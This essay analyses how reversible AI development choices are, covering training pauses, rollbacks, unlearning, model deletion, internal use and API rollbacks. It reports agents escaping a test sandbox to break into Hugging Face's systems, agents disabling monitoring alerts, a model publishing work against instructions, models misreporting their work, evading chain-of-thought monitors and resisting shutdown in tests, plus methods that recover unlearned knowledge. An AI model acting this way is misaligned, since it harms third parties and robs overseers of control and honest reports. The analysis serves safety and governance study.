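OpenAI said it would not resume training the model that had used the DNS gap, even though the reward signal already penalised the behaviour, and TechSpot reports that it planned a new run with further alignment measures. After the July attack, OpenAI (2026) had similarly deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI made a lasting choice in both cases, but ending a model's training does not erase its checkpoints, and anyone with the key can decrypt an encrypted model.

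### Anthropic's pause of selected environments

A developer can also pause only the parts of training that it distrusts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused higher-risk RL environments for its unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. During the pause, it built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape an environment, and took care that training would not reward the model for evading the classifier. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review and others were awaiting an improved classifier.

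Anthropic had tried something similar in April, when it froze all changes to the environments in its production RL for about a month. It had been creating environments faster than its staff could check them. In some runs it had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it avoids because this may teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze it flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults such as tasks that a model could cheat on, and reinstated them only after repairs.

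Anthropic also reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers from training to safeguards, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its former work, and most had done so by early summer. Counting only idle chips would therefore leave out the effect of delayed products.

The commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* points out that neither company came close to the full pause campaigners want, which would be far broader and longer. It describes Anthropic's summer pause for RL environments as more important, and plausibly much more expensive, than the other summer pause, for cyber evaluations. Anthropic has not published figures that would settle the matter.

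### What a pause preserves and what it uses up

A pause leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the developer hands nothing to anyone, so there are no copies to recover. But a pause does not undo what has already happened outside the company. OpenAI's agent had already sent its questions to the chatbot by the time the company paused in September, and by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

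During a pause, the developer still pays for staff and machines. If a company had 100,000 chips costing $2 each per hour and left them all idle for 11 days, it would waste 26.4 million chip-hours, or about $53 million. If it could put three-quarters of them to equally useful work, the waste would fall to about $13 million. OpenAI's decision to continue smaller runs, safety research and product work reduced this kind of loss, though nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much.

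A company's lead over its rivals is harder to replace than money. Suppose a rival is four months (about 122 days) behind and does not pause. If the leader stops making progress for 11 days, it loses 11 ÷ 122, or about 9 per cent, of its lead. The lead is then 111 days and stays there if both companies advance at the same speed, so regaining the lost days takes extra effort. The same pause would use up 36 per cent of a one-month lead and 3 per cent of a one-year lead.

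The share of the lead that a pause uses up is s × d ÷ L, where s is the share of the developer's progress that stops, d is the length of the pause in days, and L is the lead in days. The 9 per cent figure assumes that all progress stopped (s = 1). If half had continued, the loss would be 4.5 per cent. Two full stops of 14 and 11 days would together use up about a fifth of a four-month lead. OpenAI's two pauses were both partial, so the real loss was probably smaller, though it could have been larger if teams needed extra weeks to regain their former pace.

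These sums also count every day of training as progress, though some days may produce none. If OpenAI or Anthropic had continued for two weeks in faulty environments and then discarded the result, it would have lost the two weeks anyway, along with the computing power. The net delay from a pause is the delay it causes minus the delay the company would have suffered later without it. When a company pauses to repair a fault that would have spoiled the run, the net delay may be small or even negative.

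### How a temporary stop can become permanent

The developer may lose its entire lead, which in the example happens if the pause lasts 122 days. Until then, it can decide whether anyone will have a system of a certain capability, and it can use its remaining lead for further tests. Once the rival has caught up, the developer can still resume training immediately, but it no longer decides alone whether anyone will have such a system. If the rival has published its weights by then, the developer cannot restore the earlier situation.

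How bad this would be depends on who the rival is. An advocate of pausing can accept the arithmetic and still be willing to let a rival with better safeguards take the lead. The argument for continuing holds only if the developer behind is more reckless than the one in front. Each leading company has an interest in believing this about the others, so outsiders should want evidence beyond the companies' own opinions.

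Staff can also leave during a pause. A checkpoint contains the state of the optimizer but not the engineers' understanding of why they chose its settings or which odd results to distrust. New staff can learn much of this, but slowly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several recent departures from OpenAI, including the head of safety systems and the head of ethics. A two-week pause is unlikely to have caused them. But a pause for safety work depends on keeping the people who do that work, and a long pause gives everyone else a reason to look for another job.

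A legal halt could be hard to lift. In a 2023 essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, the researcher Matthew Barnett warned that a halt to AI development could go on indefinitely. This could happen if the law had no end date, because it would remain in force until somebody repealed it. Officials are more likely to be blamed for a disaster after lifting the halt too early than for medicines delayed or lost by keeping it. Developers would also struggle to prove that advanced systems are safe if the law forbade them to build any. Over the years, companies would dissolve their teams and investors would put their money elsewhere, leaving fewer people with a reason to press for repeal.

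A halt that nobody is able to lift would therefore need strong evidence of its own, like any other step that cannot be undone.

However, AI companies and governments would both press to end a halt long before all the engineers had left. The companies are rich, and governments want their products for commercial and military reasons. The pauses of 2026 ended after days or weeks, but they are weak evidence of how long a legislated halt would last, because each company had chosen to pause and could resume without anyone's permission.

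Even a halt that ends on time has lasting effects. If a law stops only large training runs, chips and training methods will continue to improve. The first developer to resume might then advance much further in a single run than it could have before the halt, leaving people less time to notice a problem at each stage. The law could reduce this risk by gradually raising the permitted size of training runs.

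### Pausing alone, pausing together and starting again

A pause is easier to lift when one company pauses alone than when all developers pause together. A company that pauses alone can restart when it likes, but it loses part of its lead and does nothing about the risk from its rivals' models. If every developer pauses, the distances between them stay roughly the same and the risk falls across the field, but restarting requires the consent of whoever imposed or negotiated the pause. People who fear losing a lead may therefore support a coordinated pause that people who fear a permanent halt oppose.

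Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It says that pacing within a company means a series of decisions to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Pacing across the field means establishing processes to guard against a race to the bottom, which requires governments and companies to coordinate in ways that others can verify. Anthropic says the world would benefit from such a mechanism, if lawful and effective, as soon as possible. According to Forlini, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating such pauses "across labs and across countries".

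Companies may not be free to arrange a joint pause among themselves. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and TechSpot reports that public calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow development had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A government could authorise or order a joint pause, but it would have to detect developers who trained in secret. A company that broke the agreement would gain on those that kept it, so an honest company may lose as much of its lead in an unverified joint pause as it would by pausing alone.

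A fixed end date answers the fear of permanence most directly. If a halt expires after six months unless the legislature renews it, supporters have to win a vote to extend it, rather than opponents having to win one to repeal an open-ended law. Staff and investors also know how long they have to wait. But the halt may expire before the safeguards are ready. According to Axios, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing is about companies having "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or by requirement, rather than about a fixed delay.

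Stated conditions for resuming fit Toner's view better. OpenAI set two conditions in September, and Anthropic set exit criteria for its reassigned teams, so people knew what had to happen before work could continue. Work did continue in both cases. But each company wrote its own conditions and decided for itself when it had met them, and competition gave it a reason to decide quickly. Outside evaluators could check the result, though METR and Redwood Research had not yet checked the fixes that OpenAI reported to them.

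A law could combine a fixed end date for the halt with a short list of findings that would justify an extension. The wording of the list would matter a great deal. A developer can show within weeks that its training environments no longer reach the internet, but a halt that required proof that a model is safe before it is trained would in effect be a ban, because no developer can provide that proof.

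## Keeping, restoring and deleting saved models

A developer resuming a paused run normally loads the latest checkpoint. If something went wrong earlier in training, it can load an older checkpoint and train again from there, which engineers call a *rollback*. A rollback removes everything the model learned after that checkpoint, including anything useful, and is possible only while the developer still has the file.

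### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Suppose a developer plans a 90-day training run and saves a checkpoint every week. On day 88, testers find that the model cheats on programming tasks. If the fault persists once it has appeared, they can find the last clean checkpoint with at most four tests. They test one from the middle of the run, which rules out about half of the 12 checkpoints, and repeat with those that remain. Say the last clean checkpoint is from day 56. The developer then looks for what changed after that day, such as a faulty grader, repairs it and trains again from that checkpoint, losing 32 days of computation. If the developer doesn't find the cause, the fault will probably come back.

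A rollback helps only if the cause entered training after the oldest surviving checkpoint. If the fault comes from pre-training documents, the developer may have to restart training from the beginning. What surprised Z.ai about GLM-5.3 came from post-training, so the company could have returned to the base model, but it would have lost the rest of GLM-5.3's improvement too.

Storage costs discourage developers from keeping every checkpoint. A full checkpoint for a model of GLM-5.3's size takes about 10.5 terabytes, so hourly checkpoints over 90 days would fill about 23 petabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost about $450,000 a month, compared with about $2,500 for the 12 weekly checkpoints. A developer that keeps only weekly checkpoints may have to repeat up to a week of sound training to remove a fault.

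### Correcting the faulty model instead

The developer can also start from the faulty weights and try to train the fault away. This usually costs far less than repeating a month of training, and the model keeps most of what it has learned since. *Unlearning* is training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour. In a simple version, the developer collects a *forget set* of examples to remove and a *retain set* of examples to preserve, then adjusts the weights to minimise:

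loss on the retain set − λ × loss on the forget set

Loss measures the network's mistakes, and λ sets how strongly training pushes the model to forget. Minimizing this quantity keeps the model accurate on the retain set and makes it worse on the forget set. Ideally, the result would match a model that had never trained on the forget set, which a developer can get by returning to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on that data and continuing without it.

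New methods can look close to this ideal on ordinary tests. *BLADE* (2026) introduces one and tests it on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, using a model with about 3 billion parameters. With the smallest forget set, a language model acting as judge gave BLADE a leakage score of 0.010, while seven other methods scored between 0.615 and 1.825 (lower is better). When the researchers trained unlearned models on the forget set again for a single pass, both BLADE and its closest competitor performed worse.

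That attack is severe, because training on the forget set could teach the material afresh. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a fairer design, in which a model unlearns a set of facts, is retrained on some of them and is tested on the others. If the facts are independent, the retraining contains none of the answers to the test, so any improvement must come from knowledge still in the weights. The paper cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which leading methods had recovery rates above 88 per cent.

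An attacker may not need related material to restore unlearned knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities of a model that had unlearned the knowledge in WMDP, a test covering biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Someone who fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose can therefore undo the unlearning by accident. Unlearned knowledge can also be recovered without changing the weights. *SoK* (2025), an overview of the field, reports an experiment that recovered 54 per cent of the forgotten knowledge by adding specially chosen strings of text to the prompts.

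Further training can reverse unlearning, probably because unlearning mostly blocks the path from stored knowledge to the model's answers. According to *SoK*, methods based on fine-tuning mainly change how the network's last layer weighs what earlier layers supply, and leave the knowledge in place. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* adds that one common method leaves the weights in a narrow minimum, where the loss rises steeply in every direction, so even the small shift caused by a little further training can move them out and undo the unlearning.

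Behaviour that training removed can return, as can knowledge. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on training models not to produce toxic text, cites several studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning reversed a model's alignment.

Unlearning is more useful to a developer that keeps control of the weights. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested, including its own, withstood 200 fine-tuning steps of eight examples each. But the developer can save the difference between the weights before and after unlearning and add it again to the fine-tuned model. This lowered scores on hazardous biology even for models that had since trained directly on the forget set, the data used for unlearning. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers could do this after every job with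 little compute.

Most of these experiments used models with a few billion parameters, and methods are improving. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* proposes a method that left a model with much less cyber knowledge after an attack than competing methods did. For now, a developer that needs to be sure the material is gone must still retrain from a checkpoint that never contained it.

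### OpenAI's grading mistake

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed a fault in the training of models it had already released. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. During some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, the graders could see this reasoning as well as the result. If a grader gives lower marks when the reasoning mentions misbehaviour, the model may learn to misbehave without mentioning it.

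Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI found this mistake by building an automatic detector and running it over past training runs. The faulty grader had scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts at tasks. Anthropic made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8 per cent of RL episodes for three of its models and contributed to its freeze on new training environments in April.

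OpenAI could correct its graders for future runs. For GPT-5.4 Instant, it also repeated the training and found no change in the model's monitorability score, which measures how well someone reading the reasoning can detect what the model is doing. Such a rerun needs a checkpoint from before the mistake, so old checkpoints are useful for measuring a fault as well as removing it. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its evidence for that model is that the score stayed fairly constant while the faulty grader was in use, and that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's marks.

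Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that the damage was probably small, and its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80 per cent of the concern the mistake had raised. The remaining concern is about effects too rare to show up in the score. If the model wrote that it wanted power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those, it might have stopped writing such things by the end of training without any change in its score. Those attempts would make up 15 in every million. The review gives a proportion ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error, and this weakens its argument that even so small a share could amount to more training than in most published experiments. The reviewer put the chance that the model had learned to hide anything of this kind at perhaps 3 per cent.

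Even a full rerun could not have undone everything. If GPT-5.4 Thinking did learn to leave out signs of dangerous goals, researchers who read its reasoning after release missed that evidence, and correcting the model would not add it to the old records. OpenAI also sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a flaw can spread to models that were never trained with the faulty grader. Restoring the original model would not fix them. To remove the flaw completely, OpenAI would need to know which outputs went into which models and retrain every affected one.

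### Why deleting is harder to reverse than keeping

Keeping a model is almost always better than deleting it, unless the file itself is dangerous, because the developer can still delete it later. After deleting it, the developer could only train an approximation, at the full cost of a new training run. Storing only the weights of a model of GLM-5.3's size would cost about $30 a month at the price assumed above, which is negligible by comparison.

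Keeping a saved model can be dangerous because it could be stolen, or because the company or a new owner could later decide to use it. Deletion therefore makes most sense for a model that could do great harm and has little further use in research. Even then, the developer can delete only the copies it knows about, and deletion does not undo an earlier theft.

Finding those copies takes work because a large company may have the same weights in backups, on servers in several data centres and in researchers' own folders, along with compressed and fine-tuned versions. Encryption makes disposal easier. If every copy is unreadable without a key, destroying the key disposes of them all at once. OpenAI encrypted the research prototype from the July attack on Hugging Face, which left it the option of disposing of the model this way.

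It is much easier for outsiders to check that a company has kept a model than that it has deleted one. The company can publish a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the file, and later let an inspector recompute it. No such test can show that every copy is gone. Inspectors can read access logs, question staff and watch technicians wipe the known drives, all of which makes a hidden copy less likely. But a single 20-terabyte disk can hold 13 copies of a model the size of GLM-5.3, and someone who made a copy without leaving a record could hide it by saying nothing. An agreement between rivals to delete a dangerous model would therefore depend heavily on trust, even with inspections.

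### Anthropic's promise to preserve weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It says it wants to be sure that "we aren’t irreversibly closing any doors", which is close to the argument from option value.

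Anthropic describes four drawbacks to retiring a model. Some users prefer an old model even when a new one is more capable, and researchers lose the chance to compare the two. Anthropic also thinks models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, though it calls this the most speculative of the four. Finally, models may behave unsafely to avoid being retired. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced. It strongly favoured ethical means, but turned to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors" when the scenario offered no ethical options. Anthropic hopes that models will behave better if retirement is less final, but it presents no experiment to test this.

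Anthropic's promise to keep its models leaves out checkpoints from the middle of training and prototypes that the company never used much, so Anthropic could keep the promise in full and still be unable to roll back a faulty run. The promise also lasts only as long as the company does. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its models might pass to creditors or a buyer with no interest in storing them, and the promise doesn't specify who would take over their storage. Anthropic describes it as a small, low-cost first step, which seems fair given how little storage costs.

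Customers cannot use stored weights until someone loads them onto suitable chips and runs the surrounding software. Anthropic says it retires old models because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. In Verbruggen's terms, a stored model keeps its strict identity but has lost its function for the people who relied on it. They can use the model again only if the company still has the software and decides to spend the money.

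Anthropic has done more for Claude Opus 3 than the promise requires. It retired the model on 5 January 2026, the first to go through the full process under the new commitments. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of its chat service can still choose the model, and others can apply for access through the API. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter, because it had expressed interest in sharing its "musings" in an interview before its retirement. The company has not promised to do any of this for other models, so by default only Anthropic will be able to use a retired Claude model.

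### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also finish a model, decide against releasing it and keep its parts. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

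OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. It had therefore given up a launch date and some of the post-training, but not the most expensive part of the work, and it could still change its mind about the release. Nor did it abandon the whole generation. On 26 October, it published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities and safety tests.)

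OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. It is unclear whether the new model uses GPT-6.1 Astra's base. The release came 50 days after the 28 September announcement, which is a short time to pre-train, post-train and test a model, so OpenAI probably did not start from scratch after the announcement. However, it may have had another base model ready.

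GPT-6.2 Astra may still have some of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles the inaccurate reporting that was one reason GPT-6.1 Astra was stopped. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Without comparable scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders cannot tell how much the extra weeks of work improved the model, or whether a fault survived in a base that both versions share.

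## Using a model inside the company that built it

A developer that decides against releasing a model can still use it internally. Its engineers may have the model write code, analyse experiments or prepare training data, often long before any outsider gets access. The company runs every copy and knows every user, so it can cut off all access at once without breaking a promise to a customer. But switching the model off doesn't undo the work it has done, which other people may already have built on.

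### Code that stays after the model has gone

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Merging code means accepting it into the shared code from which a company builds its products and tools. Anthropic's figure doesn't measure how closely people checked the code before merging it.

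Suppose a company like this learned that its model had been adding subtle flaws to its code. It could not just delete the model's work, because the remaining fifth of its recent code would not run alone, so it would have to review the model's changes. If the company merges 10,000 changes a month and the model writes 80 per cent of them, six months of use leaves 48,000 changes to check. At half an hour each, that is 24,000 hours, or a month's work for 150 engineers. All these numbers except the 80 per cent are invented, and half an hour may be too little to find a well-hidden flaw. The company could have another model review the changes, but that model must not have learned from the suspect one.

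Most companies keep their code in a version control system, which records every change and can reverse it. Reversing yesterday's change takes seconds, but an older change is harder to remove because people have since written code that relies on it. If the model wrote a function that loads training data, and engineers then wrote 40 programs that use it, removing the function would break all 40.

Other code may rely on those programs. If every piece of code gained one new dependent each month, a single piece would grow into a group of 64 after six months. Real growth is slower, since dependents overlap and a lot of code is never reused, but removal still gets harder the longer the model's work stays in use.

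Engineers can sometimes avoid this by writing a replacement that takes the same inputs and returns the same outputs, so the 40 programs keep working. The replacement doesn't undo anything the faulty function did while it was running. If the function damaged a dataset, someone has to rebuild the dataset and then check whatever the company made from it.

### Research decisions and successor models

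A company also acts on what its models report. Suppose a model compares two training methods and reports that the first is better, so the company abandons the second. Six months later, researchers discover that the model left failed runs out of its report. This is a realistic worry because GPT-6.2 Astra tends to leave obstacles out of its reports. The researchers can repeat the comparison if they kept the data. But if the second method was better, they can't easily make up the six months of work they would have done on it. They may also struggle to list the other decisions that the faulty report influenced, since version control systems don't record which reports people relied on.

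A model's influence on its successors is even harder to remove. A company may use one model to write practice tasks for the next, produce examples for it to imitate, or grade its attempts. In each case, the later model's weights partly depend on the earlier model's output. As with OpenAI's grading mistake, the only sure way to remove that influence is to retrain every affected model.

OpenAI had to trace related models after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, staff had reported by 23 July that all work with the family of research models mainly responsible had stopped, and the company had locked down the weights. On 25 July, it also stopped training and running derivative models. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been used little. The company had overlooked this checkpoint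 on its own machines for six days, and tracing every dataset and grade that a model contributed to other models would probably be harder.

A model that does engineering work also needs permission to change the company's systems. In *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, Ghaffary (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off some of its alerts while working on two internal coding tasks. OpenAI listed no affected outside parties and said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. A company can restore a monitor's settings within minutes, but it can't go back and raise the alerts the monitor missed in the meantime.

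### A paused model and a result that stayed public

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI used a new model internally on a limited scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods. It had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known mathematical claim by Paul Erdős. The model often kept trying when earlier models would have stopped at an obstacle, and it sometimes acted outside its restrictions in ways that OpenAI had not seen in its tests.

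OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions and can pause a session. It then restored limited access, and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, but it could otherwise have destroyed unsaved work. The replays are also limited evidence because, as OpenAI notes, a model may not repeat the same action in a reconstructed environment.

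OpenAI could withdraw and restore access to this model as it liked, but the model had already published one of its results outside the company. During an internal evaluation, the model had worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had found a better way to reduce the step size during training. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions and submitted its result on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

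OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several contestants had already seen it and used the method. Six successive record entries cite the submission, the first at 3,030 training steps and the last at 2,890. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the contest. A competitor's model had therefore used an idea from an unreleased OpenAI model, even though nobody outside OpenAI had access to that model or its weights.

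OpenAI could not reverse this disclosure, even though the trial was small. The disclosure was harmless and helped the contestants, but a dangerous method could have spread in the same way. OpenAI presents the episode as support for starting with limited deployment, because use revealed faults that its tests had missed while the company could still withdraw access.

### The Hugging Face incident

Companies also run models internally to test them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with their safeguards reduced to show their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. An internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release was mainly responsible. Most of the agents already had the answer they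 needed, and the intrusion did not improve their scores.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. The Record, citing Hugging Face, reports that they took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and spent more than two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure. OpenAI (2026) later found that the models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

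OpenAI could have stopped its own models at any time, but it did not know that it needed to. Hugging Face shut out the last of the agents on 13 July, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, after an alert about activity in its own systems, and connected its agents to the attack the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. One of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance.

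A different internal model triggered the 19 July alert. Its agents had found material that the earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to gain administrator access. Switching off the first model on 13 July would not have prevented this, because the material would still have been there.

Both companies contained most of the damage to their own systems. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and began rebuilding the affected computer cluster, along with its database and storage. Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets and confirmed that its software packages were clean. 80,000 Hours concludes that the attack required an emergency response but did no major damage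 to Hugging Face or its customers.

The data leak was harder to undo. Some agents had copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face can remove such a dataset, but not any copies that people downloaded while it was public. The owner of a private test also has less reason to trust later scores if the questions may have leaked, because a model might have seen them in training. The stolen credentials matter less now that Hugging Face has replaced them.

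Hugging Face's staff also had to spend time on the emergency, and the company advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. None of these people had agreed to OpenAI's test. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that California filed a complaint against OpenAI on 17 November, citing the attack and seeking civil penalties. Such penalties normally go to the state, so they might not compensate Hugging Face.

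Withdrawing a model's access only prevents further actions. If the model has already acted on someone else's system, the owner has to repair the effects, and can start only after learning about them.

OpenAI has therefore had to work out which organisations to notify. It had notified over 100 by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The notices came from a wider review of its agents' activity, so the recipients were not necessarily victims of the July attack. Nor did they necessarily have a break-in, because OpenAI also sends a notice when it can't establish whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public. TechSpot reports that OpenAI has found no other compromise as large or as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

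TechSpot reports that in June an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that the authorities did not learn of it until September. The law does not always require a company to report such events. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's law on advanced AI requires developers to tell the state only about incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running in July.

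### What keeps internal use reversible

A company can undo most effects of using a model internally if it keeps the model off outside networks, logs everything the model does, labels the model's contributions, and has a person approve any lasting change.

Isolation from outside networks matters most, because it keeps the model's actions on machines that the company can repair. But the isolation has to work in practice, and in July OpenAI's agents had internet access that the company had not meant to give them. Isolation also makes a model less useful, since a coding agent without a connection cannot download a software library or read its current documentation. OpenAI wrote in July that it was tightening its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", and the training pauses that followed added to the delay. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses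 for years* reports, from a single unnamed source, that an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August.

Complete logs let a company find out afterwards what a model changed and whom it affected. Storing them costs much less than searching them. OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of records, which would cost about $1 million a month to store at the $20 per terabyte assumed earlier for checkpoints. Searching them occupies roughly 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day, or at least $15 million a month. OpenAI expected the review to take months, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*.

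Reading the logs as the model works can prevent some of this expense, though monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the same incident. The logs and monitors also have to be kept where the model cannot alter them, because agents have turned off OpenAI's alerts.

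Labels record which version of which model produced each change, dataset and report. In the invented company, people and the model together merge 60,000 changes in six months. If one version of the model turned out to be faulty, the company would have to review all of them unless they were labeled. With labels, it could find the 48,000 changes the model wrote and review only the quarter that came from the faulty version, which is 12,000.

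A program can attach most of these labels automatically, with almost no extra work. Mixed work is harder to label, such as a draft that an engineer has half rewritten or an idea that came up in a conversation with the model. The company can label all of it as the model's work, which makes the review larger, or leave some of the model's influence unrecorded. For training data, the company also has to record which later models used each example and keep that record for as long as any of those models is in use.

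Human approval takes the most staff time. Spending ten minutes on each of the 8,000 changes the model writes every month would occupy about eight engineers full-time at the invented company. After approving hundreds of sound changes, they would probably stop looking closely. Checking each action separately also misses a problem OpenAI found with its long-running model, which could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

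It makes more sense for people to approve only the changes that would be hard to reverse, such as deleting data, altering permissions, sending anything outside the company or training another model on the output. Even this slows work. OpenAI made the first version of its new safeguards deliberately cautious, and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less often. The delay is worst for models that work for days without supervision, because a request for approval at midnight may wait until morning.

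## Offering a model through an API

A company that offers its model through an API or a chat service such as ChatGPT still runs every copy, so it can change or stop all future answers. But customers may already have acted on earlier answers, built products around them or used them to train other models.

### What a provider can change

The fastest change is usually to the *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the provider places before every conversation. The model processes these instructions each time, so changes take effect immediately, without training. However, the model may follow the new instructions only partly.

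Many providers also run *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. A provider can make a classifier stricter within minutes by lowering the score at which it blocks a request. Updating it to recognise a new trick takes longer, because staff have to collect examples, retrain the classifier and check how many harmless requests it now blocks.

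If the fault is in the model itself, the provider can restore an earlier version, as long as it has kept the weights. It loads them onto its servers and moves users over gradually so that no server is overloaded. It can also limit what customers do with the current version, for instance by switching off web search or sending some requests to a weaker model. These limits are usually settings in the surrounding software, so the provider can lift them as easily as it imposed them.

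To ban a customer, the provider rejects the customer's key, a secret code that identifies the account. The ban takes effect at once, but the customer may open another account under a different name. To withdraw a model altogether, the provider sets its servers to answer every request for it with an error message.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

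Noticing the fault therefore took longer than correcting it. OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. One likely cause of the flattery was a new reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The trial relied on similar signals, so it would have been poor at detecting a model that pleased people too much.

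The rollback restored the old model exactly, but it did not undo any impulsive decisions people had made that weekend with the model's encouragement.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

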